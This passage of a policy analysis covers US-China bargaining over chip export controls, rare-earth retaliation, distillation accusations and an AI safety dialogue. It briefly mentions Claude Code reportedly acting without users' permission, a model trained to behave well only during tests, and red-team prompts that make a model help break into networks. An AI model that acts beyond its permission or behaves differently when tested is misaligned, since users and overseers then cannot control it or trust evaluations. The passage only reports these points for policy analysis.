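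The advisory contains at least one careless error. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out after the period the advisory gives. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to want the underlying evidence before accepting every detail.

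Independent evidence supports the broader claim that Chinese developers relied on American models. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the release was delayed, partly because of better defences against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new rule on rented computing power could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Z.ai steadily released competitive models for nearly two years after its listing, so the listing seems to have slowed it much less than these later measures may.

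China denies the charge. Its embassy in Washington called a similar accusation in April "baseless", according to The Straits Times. Xiao reports that when Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies that summer, the commerce ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Both the Beijing summit and the New York dialogue went ahead, although the April accusation came shortly before the summit and the September one less than two weeks before the dialogue.

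Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote that by mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation. American companies were relying on technical defences instead. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had made it easier to extract a model's reasoning. The next notable listings, in November, targeted suspected middlemen. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reported that BIS had added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, had reportedly run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

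Leaving the model companies off the list matters for safety talks because the six accused companies include several of China's strongest developers. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand the most advanced models but governments make the decisions. If one of Moonshot's agents began attacking foreign networks, Chinese officials could answer an American call, but they would need Moonshot's engineers to explain what was happening and how to stop it. Neither government has announced a role for any of the six companies in the SI Dialogue. The companies could answer questions through Chinese officials. This would be slower and lose detail, but an American delegation would not have to meet with a company that the FBI has accused of malicious copying.

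Defences against distillation may also interfere with safety testing. A Chinese researcher testing an American model for dangerous behaviour may send thousands of similar questions from a new account and ask for the reasoning behind each answer, which looks a lot like distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so the researcher could unknowingly measure altered answers. The two countries could avoid this by registering accounts for approved tests, but someone would have to decide which Chinese researchers to trust.

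### One department with two roles

That decision might fall to the Commerce Department, which contains both BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body. Bessent wants to exchange testing practices with China, and CAISI is the obvious American body to do the technical work. But the department also chairs the committee that put Zhipu and BAAI on the Entity List.

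A Chinese laboratory would therefore have reason to be careful with CAISI. If it admitted that its new model is good at finding ways into computer networks and asked for help with safeguards, a tester would find the warning useful, but an export control official might treat it as evidence that the laboratory's work has military value. There is no public evidence that BIS has ever used information given to CAISI in confidence to justify a listing, but a laboratory's lawyers would have to consider the possibility, just as their American counterparts consider the risk of an illegal export.

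Having CAISI and BIS in the same department could also help. CAISI's staff could explain to BIS which test methods are harmless, and a commerce secretary who wanted an exchange to succeed could press for a quick licence. The secretary could also forbid the department to use information supplied for safety purposes to build a case for a listing, though Chinese laboratories would have to take that promise largely on trust.

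BIS has removed organisations from its list before to help joint research. The Federal Register notice that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, which BIS said would reduce barriers to cooperation on energy, including "joint research and development". But Washington was courting India as a partner, and the committee is unlikely to agree unanimously to remove Z.ai. A narrower exception for safety tests, modelled on the one for standards, would keep Z.ai on the list but let the Californian company send its 500 scenarios.

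## How has Chinese retaliation changed the bargaining?

In Geneva in May 2024, American officials listened to China's complaint about export controls and offered nothing. China then showed that it could withhold minerals that American factories could not easily buy elsewhere. Eighteen months after the Geneva meeting, the United States suspended an export control as part of a deal with Beijing.

The deal covers only some of each country's restrictions and expires on 10 January 2027. China has also turned down much of what Washington offered outside the deal, including most of the Nvidia chips that Trump allowed Chinese companies to buy.

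### China's instruments

China made no advanced chip that Americans depended on, so it responded to the first chip rules by restricting raw materials. In August 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips, radar and infrared equipment. In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration's largest package of controls, it banned sales of both metals and antimony to the United States. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

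In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China extended its export controls to rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It required licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles keep their strength. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90 per cent.

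China also has two main lists of foreign companies, of which the unreliable entity list is the harsher. The 11 American firms that China added to it on 4 April 2025 could no longer trade with the country or make new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The export control list is closer to the American Entity List because it cuts a company off only from dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China added 16 American organisations to that list in the same month.

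In June 2026, China added ten more US firms to its export control list and barred Chinese government agencies from buying the products of 46 others. It was responding to the Pentagon, which had just expanded its list of Chinese companies with alleged military links. China Daily's *China slaps export controls on 10 US firms* (2026) quotes Liao Fan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as saying that such responses would form a "deterrence mechanism" and make Washington think twice.

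China also retaliates by investigating American firms. It opened antitrust cases against Nvidia in December 2024 and the chip designer Qualcomm in October 2025. A case can hurt a company before any finding, because customers start looking for other suppliers, and the government can later drop the case as a concession. In August 2026 the commerce ministry opened China's first national security investigation into foreign trade, covering imported printers and copiers that run foreign software. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) lists the investigation, tighter controls on drone exports and penalties for seven American organisations as responses to restrictions by the US telecoms regulator and the Department of Homeland Security. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reported that the ministry called its response "overall restrained".

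Customs delays are the least visible form of retaliation. Officials can hold a shipment at the border without publishing a rule, so the other government has no text to protest against.

### How a rare-earth licence works

An exporter who wants to sell dysprosium abroad applies to China's commerce ministry and states who will use it and for what. The ministry decides case by case, so it can approve a carmaker's order, refuse a missile maker's, and leave a third applicant waiting for months. BIS has the same choices when a seller asks to send a chip to China. Both governments have this power because other suppliers are scarce, since a new refinery or an advanced chip factory takes years to build. Both governments also learn from the applications which foreign companies depend on them most.

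Restricting rare-earth licences does damage much faster than chip controls, though. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy new chips can keep using its old ones, and the damage appears later as a weaker model or a delayed release. A car factory stops when it runs out of magnets, which is why Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025. Minerals are therefore more useful for reaching a quick bargain, because the other government hears from its manufacturers within weeks and Beijing can relieve the pressure by signing some licences. This leverage is weaker in the long run, since each shortage gives buyers a reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Chip controls similarly give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

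The ministry can also slow deliveries without refusing anyone. In a video call on 6 November 2026, a year after China had promised to let more minerals through, Bessent and Greer were still pressing He Lifeng to deliver them. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reported that they wanted China to act immediately. The Chinese side complained in the same call about new American restrictions, so each government accused the other of not keeping to the truce.

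### Six weeks in autumn 2025

The two governments had traded an export control for minerals once before that autumn. In May 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of chip-design software to China while complaining that China was approving magnet licences too slowly. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed at talks in London to approve more licences.

On 29 September BIS issued what became known as the Affiliates Rule. Until then, an Entity List entry covered only the companies it named. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate" (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). For example, if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a sensor maker in Shenzhen and another owned 25 per cent, their combined stake would be 55 per cent, so an American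 supplier would need a licence to sell to the sensor maker. If the sensor maker owned half of a software firm, the supplier would need a licence to sell to that firm too.

The rule closed a gap that had let listed companies buy through subsidiaries with different names. It also applied to thousands of companies that no American official had examined.

China responded on 9 October with the broadest mineral rules it had ever issued. They added five rare earths to the licence list and covered refining technology, some lithium batteries and graphite. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) also mentions certain industrial diamonds. For the first time, the rules applied to goods made outside China. A German company that made a magnet with Chinese dysprosium would have needed Beijing's permission to sell it to a motor factory in Ohio, even if the dysprosium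 made up only 0.1 per cent of the magnet's value.

Chinese officials had borrowed a good deal from American law. Their rules' reach into foreign factories resembles the foreign direct product rule that BIS applies to chips made in Taiwan. The ministry would normally reject applications from companies on China's own lists and from subsidiaries at least half owned by them, the same threshold as in the Affiliates Rule. It would also review case by case any sale for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for research on AI with potential military uses. A licensing system for metals had thus become a way to control who could build advanced chips and, indirectly, military AI.

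China's commerce ministry blamed its mineral rules on a series of American restrictions since trade talks in Madrid that September, including the Affiliates Rule. But China announced the mineral rules only ten days after the Affiliates Rule came out, and eight of those days fell in a Chinese national holiday. Officials had probably drafted most of the mineral rules earlier and were waiting for an occasion, so the Affiliates Rule was probably not their sole cause.

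On 10 October Trump wrote that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi in South Korea later that month. He threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on critical software. Within two days he told people not to worry about China. Bessent and He Lifeng settled the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and the presidents met in Busan on 30 October.

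This is the only case since 2022 in which a new American control nearly led to the cancellation of a leaders' meeting, and it was Trump who threatened to stay away. Washington's response to Chinese retaliation may therefore endanger talks more than China's anger at a control does.

### The truce and its expiry dates

At Busan the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its rules of 9 October for the same period. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, for slightly longer. It promised general licences, which cover many shipments at once, for those minerals and for rare earths and graphite. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*, judged that the licences would in effect remove some controls dating from 2023. Trump halved a 20 per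 cent tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, and the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

China's retaliation had undone a new American rule, but the older and more important chip controls stayed in force. China also kept its licensing requirements for the seven rare earths it had restricted in April.

A year later, the two governments extended the suspensions by a few weeks and settled none of the disputes behind them.

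| Measure | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 29 September 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's wider rules on rare earths, batteries and graphite | 9 October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| China's unreliable entity measures against 11 US firms | 4 April 2025 | On hold for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | April 2025 | On hold for two months from 10 November 2026; exporters still need licences |
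| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | October 2022, with later additions | In force |

The Affiliates Rule applied for only six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. China had planned to start enforcing the foreign-made goods part of its own rules on 1 December, but the truce stopped it before then. The Bureau of Industry and Security has not withdrawn the Affiliates Rule. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) still describes the rule as stayed and says the bureau will consider public comments in future rulemaking. A subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can therefore buy ordinary American goods today, but a careful supplier would hesitate to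 sign a contract that runs past 10 January.

These suspensions have an end date, so both governments must act to keep them in place. If BIS does nothing before 10 January, the Affiliates Rule returns automatically, and China's rules would return in the same way. An official who wants to escalate therefore does not need to draft anything or defend a new decision in public. The arrangement also keeps the negotiators meeting, since someone must agree to each extension.

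The two sides' pauses no longer end on exactly the same date. The Straits Times wrote that the latest extension brought the gallium pause into line with the rest of the truce, but Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) gives the pause's new end date as 27 January, 17 days after the others. If Washington let the Affiliates Rule return on 10 January, Beijing could respond by letting the gallium ban return on 27 January, though neither government has said this was the plan.

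### The chips in Hong Kong

Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 looked like a concession to China. No Chinese chip yet matches the H200 for training AI models, and Bessent says it is the best that China can buy under licence. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in all, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the limit at 100,000 each.

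In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under import licences granted case by case, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. In mid-September Chinese customs was still blocking the rest.

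By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If the stockpile figure is right, nearly all of it must have built up after Kessler spoke. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that reached the city legally had already cleared American controls. They were kept from the mainland because China was withholding import approval.

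On 20 November Bessent gave a different impression, describing "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" as they tried to build their own chip industry, AsiaOne reported. He was probably right about the government's motive. Chinese officials worry about depending on American technology, and they reportedly want companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model) and keep the limited H200 supply for training.

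But "few orders" is misleading, because Chinese companies wanted the H200 and their government would not let them have many. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times the price a year before. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Unless the 600,000 chips shipped to Hong Kong were sent on speculation, there were orders for the H200 too.

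### Does relaxing a control buy goodwill?

Chinese retaliation seems not to have changed the bargaining over the H200 much. The sale gave Chinese technology companies something they wanted, but Beijing had other priorities. Three-quarters of a million American chips would have taken business from Chinese chipmakers just as the government was trying to build them up. Beijing also had reason to doubt that the supply would last. Trump had stopped sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. China's internet regulator then responded by summoning Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip.

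The relaxation of controls on the H200 did not protect American companies from countermeasures in 2026. China added American firms to its lists in June and took more steps in August. It was responding to other American restrictions, so these actions do not prove that Beijing ignored the H200 decision. They do suggest that it treats each measure separately and expects each to draw a response.

There is some evidence on the other side. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing cares a lot about Trump's general attitude to technology exports. In November Trump had lobbied Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling chips to China. Wilder told the news service whose report The Straits Times carried that China would regard this as "a huge victory". If so, relaxing a control might earn goodwill as a sign that the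 president is friendly, even if the chips stay in a warehouse. Nobody knows how China would have behaved in 2026 if Trump had kept the H200 ban.

The H200 is also a limited test, because it was Nvidia's second-best chip. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still restricts, sold in China for more than 20 million yuan each, over three times as much as H200 servers. Beijing might have been more eager to accept Blackwell chips, or the machines to make its own chips. Worries about dependence would apply at least as strongly to Blackwell chips, but much less to chipmaking machines, which help China do without imports.

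Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for a named Chinese concession, with the same date on both, and each side could see whether the other had complied. Washington got what it bargained for, though deliveries were slow. By contrast, the United States relaxed its control on the H200 after trade negotiations without any published Chinese promise in return, and China did not take all the chips. An American official who hopes to improve the atmosphere for AI talks by loosening a control should first find out whether Beijing wants what is on offer. According to the US trade representative, chip controls did not come up when the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026.

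### Did retaliation make Washington want stability?

The strongest evidence that Chinese retaliation changed the bargaining comes from October 2025. Trump went from threatening a 100 per cent tariff to suspending an export control in under a month, and the main change in that time was the prospect of losing Chinese rare earths. The Straits Times reported that China's mineral controls helped pressure Washington to back down. The later delay in listing DeepSeek also suggests that retaliation had an effect. Biden's officials had refused to negotiate over the controls, but Trump's negotiated over them twice in 2025, first over design software and then over the Affiliates Rule.

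Chinese retaliation probably helped the AI talks indirectly. Bessent, Greer and He began meeting regularly in Geneva in May 2025 to stop a trade war in which tariffs had risen above 100 per cent and China had begun to ration rare earths. The first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place sixteen months later, in the eighth round of those consultations. The truce also allowed the exchange of state visits at which the leaders agreed to the dialogue. Trump probably would not have gone to Beijing in May 2026 if the tariffs and mineral rules announced the previous October had all taken effect.

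However, the desire for stability does not explain why AI was on the agenda. The trade talks ran for more than a year before any AI safety dialogue began, and it began only after Mythos had alarmed American officials. Trump also wanted to sell soybeans and aircraft, and he might have sought calm for that reason even without a threat to mineral supplies.

Washington's wish for stability also has limits. The Pentagon's additions to its list in June, the telecoms restrictions over the summer and the November rule on rented computing power all came during the truce. The administration seems to have become more careful about timing and the most provocative steps, but it has continued with many others. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States did not want to decouple from China's economy and needed only "to de-risk". If that means finding other sources of rare earths, success would gradually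 remove one of Washington's reasons for restraint.

### Since the November rule

China threatened countermeasures the day after BIS filed the rule on rented computing power, but it then passed up an easy chance to impose one. The suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on 27 November, and Beijing could have cut off American buyers simply by letting it expire. Instead, it extended the suspension on 24 November. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced that it would buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped to meet a promise from the May summit.

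As of 25 November, nine days after BIS filed the rule, China had announced no countermeasure to it. Wilder said officials had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, though they may have announced it a few days early to send Trump a message. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a fight before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

The restraint may not last. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was "having some patience" and would judge by the effect on Chinese companies. That effect could be large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reported that the new American controls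 had already led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to halt some shipments to Chinese buyers. But existing foreign data centres have until 17 February to get licences, so Beijing may not know the full damage until after both of its mineral pauses end.

Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said China was treating the new curbs separately from the truce, while keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further. The extension fits that description well, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that Beijing is waiting to see what Trump offers in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

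### One negotiation for chips, minerals and AI

The September talks in New York covered AI safety along with almost everything else the two governments disagreed about. The News International's *US, China to discuss AI, trade, and rare earths* (2026) described an agenda that included AI safeguards, the expiring truce, tariff cuts and farm purchases. The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the same officials were preparing possible agreements on both trade and AI. The outcomes also mix AI with other issues. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported that when China extended its pause on measures against 11 American firms in November, its commerce ministry said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in the eighth round of consultations. That round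 included the first AI dialogue.

Retaliation is a large part of the reason AI moved into the trade talks. If China had only protested the chip controls, diplomats could have kept hearing those protests in a separate AI meeting, as they did at Geneva in 2024. Once China responded by restricting mineral exports, export controls became a matter for Bessent and He, who could trade them against tariffs and purchases. The two already had a forum when their leaders wanted to discuss AI.

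But issues on the same agenda are not necessarily linked. Minerals and the Affiliates Rule clearly are, since each government suspended its rule because the other did. The main chip controls are less clearly linked, because Washington has kept them through every round. For AI safety, the only evidence of linkage is the shared forum. Zhao offers the only direct observation available, that China has been trying to keep the AI dispute from affecting the truce.

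The shared forum could still matter a good deal in January. The US trade representative expects to finish an investigation of Chinese overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs. The truce expires ten days later. A dispute over steel or electric cars could bring back the Affiliates Rule and the mineral bans, and occupy Bessent and He for months. Neither government has said who would run the AI dialogue in that case, or whether the incident channel would stay open.

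## Why does Beijing suspect that US safety proposals are meant to hold it back?

Many Chinese officials and scholars think Washington's chip controls and safety proposals are both meant to keep China behind. China made a short version of this argument in its protest at Geneva, and Chinese writers have since developed it.

Part of Beijing's suspicion is easy to support, because American officials did want the export controls to slow Chinese AI, as Chhabra has said openly. But it doesn't follow that the safety proposals have the same aim, because a government can want to stay ahead of a rival and also want the rival's systems not to cause a disaster.

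### A day in October 2023

The US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip export rules on 17 October 2023, citing China's military modernisation (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of Chinese principles for AI, in Beijing the next morning, when it was still the evening of the 17th in Washington (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

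Chinese officials probably did not write the Initiative overnight in reply to that rule, but the first chip rule was a year old by then, and they clearly had such measures in mind. The version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also calls for a system of tests based on levels of risk and asks developers to make their models more predictable. China thus put access to the technology and its safety in one document, and a government that proposes tests while withholding chips follows only half of it. That same Wednesday, the state newspaper Global Times contrasted the Initiative with the new American restrictions.

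### The conditions of August 2026

Three weeks before the New York talks, Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published the most detailed official-sounding version of the complaint, *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026). Beijing often uses the account to signal its thinking, according to Bloomberg.

The account chose Anthropic because the company warns about the dangers of AI and also campaigns for chip controls. It cited an essay in which Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should control the AI supply chain and limit rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic had also published a policy paper on 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead of China and dominates the writing of AI rules.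 The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the company had recommended tougher measures against China instead of dialogue. Researchers at Fudan were wary even when Anthropic called on all the major laboratories to slow down or pause. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before.

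Yuyuantantian wrote that serious talks would require the two countries to separate real security threats from technological competition, and to decide together where the line falls. It complained that Washington was calling Chinese models a threat because they were cheaper and more open. But the account also wrote that the two countries could jointly test and restrict abilities that might do serious harm, as long as nobody secretly interfered with ordinary research and business.

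The account also wanted the United States to show that safety rules bound American companies. It said Washington should investigate its own developers, publish how they identify users, and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict the release of models or disclose their risks. It had some grounds for doubting American rules. It noted that a US executive order gave the government 30 days of access before a model's release, down from 90 in an early version, and kept the arrangement voluntary.

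The condition about drawing the line is fair but hard to meet, because a model that finds software flaws is both a useful commercial product and a weapon. To support the condition about American companies, Yuyuantantian relied mostly on complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which it accused of sending out users' data and acting without their permission. Those complaints concern privacy and control of a user's computer, so they are weak evidence of how a company handles a model that could help to attack a power grid. The account also did not offer to put Chinese developers through the same audits.

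### Safety and security in one word

In English, people who worry about accidents usually talk about AI "safety", and officials who restrict chips talk about national "security". Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both. In Yuyuantantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), a post published after the September talks, a Chinese researcher who works with Western safety groups described this as a basic problem. Translation alone can therefore make a proposal for safety tests sound like part of the policy behind the chip controls.

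Some Chinese scholars also think American policy has blurred the difference between safety and strategic competition. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) argues that Washington used to be concerned mainly with ethical risks and algorithmic harm, but moved towards strategic competition while keeping some of the language of safety. Xiao's example is distillation, which American companies have used on one another's models but which became a national security issue once Chinese companies were involved. Xiao warns against letting security arguments become "tools of exclusion".

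In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai similarly argues that the Biden administration's "small yard" kept growing as officials extended controls from chips to equipment, software and memory, until the target was the whole process by which China develops advanced AI. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance recorded further US moves before the leaders met at the 2026 summit in Beijing. The White House issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models, and a House committee advanced a bill to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment.

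American officials have also brought commercial grievances into the safety talks. Before the September round, a source said Washington wanted to raise distillation there, along with the danger of Chinese models that could conduct cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. An American could defend raising distillation as a safety issue, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but a Chinese official could just as easily see a company asking its government to protect its products.

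Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers see a longer pattern, in which the United States seeks guardrails when its lead in a technology is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. This theory is a little too convenient, because it explains both an American offer of guardrails and an American refusal as attempts to hold others back, so no American policy could count against it.

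A better argument is that a limit on development, whatever the motive behind it, can protect the American lead even if it applies equally to both countries. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries pause development for six months. China will still be eight months behind when the pause ends, though it might otherwise have narrowed the gap. A Chinese official could therefore oppose the pause while fully believing that the Americans were afraid of AI. The incident channel has no such effect, since a government can report an accident without slowing its laboratories.

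### Could joint testing become spying?

Checking an AI model thoroughly may require access to its training data, code and weights, whereas inspectors can verify limits on nuclear weapons partly by counting objects. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some Chinese experts therefore fear that joint evaluations, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies and perhaps on their government customers.

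A "white-box" inspection lets testers look inside the model, while a "black-box" inspection only lets them send it questions and study the answers. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts would probably treat deep white-box inspection as a red line. Black-box testing reveals less, but it is less convincing because the developer could present a different version of the model or train it to behave well during the test.

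Even a black-box test can produce useful intelligence. If American testers found a prompt that got a Chinese model to help break into a certain kind of network, they would have found both a safety problem and a way to misuse the model. They could tell the developer, US cyber forces, or both.

Some American arguments for the talks are unlikely to calm these fears. In July 2026, Chow reported, former US officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade American sceptics that the dialogue served US interests, but to a Chinese security official, seeking insight into China's vulnerabilities would sound much like espionage.

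Chinese reactions vary with how much each proposal would reveal.

| Proposal | What China would reveal or give up | Chinese reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some facts about a failure | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Comparing test methods | How its testers work | Cai thinks it possible without touching trade secrets |
| Black-box tests | What a model can do and where its safeguards fail | Doubts about whether results can be verified |
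| White-box inspection | Weights, code and training data | A likely red line |
| Limits on releasing dangerous models | Speed, and some freedom to publish models | Yuyuantantian wanted the US to bind its own companies first |

American experts in Track II meetings have replied that the two countries don't need to share core models. They suggest starting with standards, biosecurity assessments and rules on what AI agents may do, Geopolitechs reports. That would avoid most of the espionage problem, but it would not address another Chinese worry, that a later US administration or Congress could use whatever China had disclosed to accuse it of breaking its promises.

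### The security dilemma

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions and each has to prepare for the worse possibility. Cai sees the same paradox in AI, according to a summary in the newsletter AI Safety China: the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become without shared guardrails.

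Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to keep criminals from using it, but gave access to the American and British governments and to partners such as Amazon, Apple and Google. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to China's intelligence ministry, saw this as an attempt to preserve American leadership and, in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), called the group an "exclusive AI club". Members could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, but a Chinese bank could not. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials also worried that somebody would use Mythos to attack China. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but it left China more exposed and gave it another reason to build its own model, as Washington feared it would.

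The security dilemma is worse when outsiders cannot tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, calls the ease of telling them apart "distinguishability". It depends partly on the technology, since the same chip can run a shopping app or a missile simulation. Kot adds that it also depends on how far the country that owns the technology obliges private companies to serve the state, and on how closely its civilian and military industries are connected. Stronger obligations or closer connections make it harder for foreigners to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian.

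Kot uses this idea to explain American export policy. Since the 1990s the United States had approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. That policy became harder to apply as Xi's government drew companies and the military closer together, and US officials moved from restricting particular users to restricting advanced technology for the whole country. On this account, the United States could have adopted broad controls without intending to keep China poor.

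But Kot acknowledges that scholars disagree on whether export controls are defensive or offensive. The controls keep a state's technology out of a rival's hands, and they also stop the rival from building an industry. An American official may sincerely have the first effect in mind while a Chinese official sees only the second.

The thesis tests its theory on one country and warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between a free-market America and a state-run China. It also discusses a rival explanation, which many Chinese writers believe, that a leading power cuts off technology to a rising one to keep its lead. If they are right, there is no misunderstanding for a dialogue to clear up. Kot prefers the security dilemma partly because it explains how each country reacts to the other and partly because it leaves more room for reducing the competition, though the second reason is not evidence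 that the theory is true.

Kot's test can also be applied to the United States. Yuyuantantian wrote that the Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations before falling out with Anthropic over who should decide how to use the model. The account concluded that Anthropic wanted to write the rules itself. But the dispute suggests that American companies can refuse their government, which should reassure Beijing somewhat.

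### What a new control should teach China

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a new restriction should change Chinese officials' minds about an American safety offer. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the offer is sincere, meaning that Washington mainly wants to reduce shared dangers, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington mainly wants to slow China down. If the offer is sincere, they see a 60 per cent chance that Washington would still tighten its controls before the next meeting, because it also has military worries. If the offer is insincere, they put the chance at 90 per cent.

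Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, Chinese officials would compare how likely Washington's latest action would be if it sincerely wanted safety with how likely it would be if it wanted to hold China back.

| What Washington does | Sincere and does this | Insincere and does this | Chance that it is sincere, given this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightens controls | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40% |
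| Holds back | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 80% |

Tightening export controls lowers Beijing's belief in American sincerity from 50 to 40 per cent, while restraint raises it to 80. Restraint has the larger effect because an insincere government would rarely show it. If Washington tightened controls again before the following meeting, and the same probabilities applied, Beijing's belief would fall to about 31 per cent.

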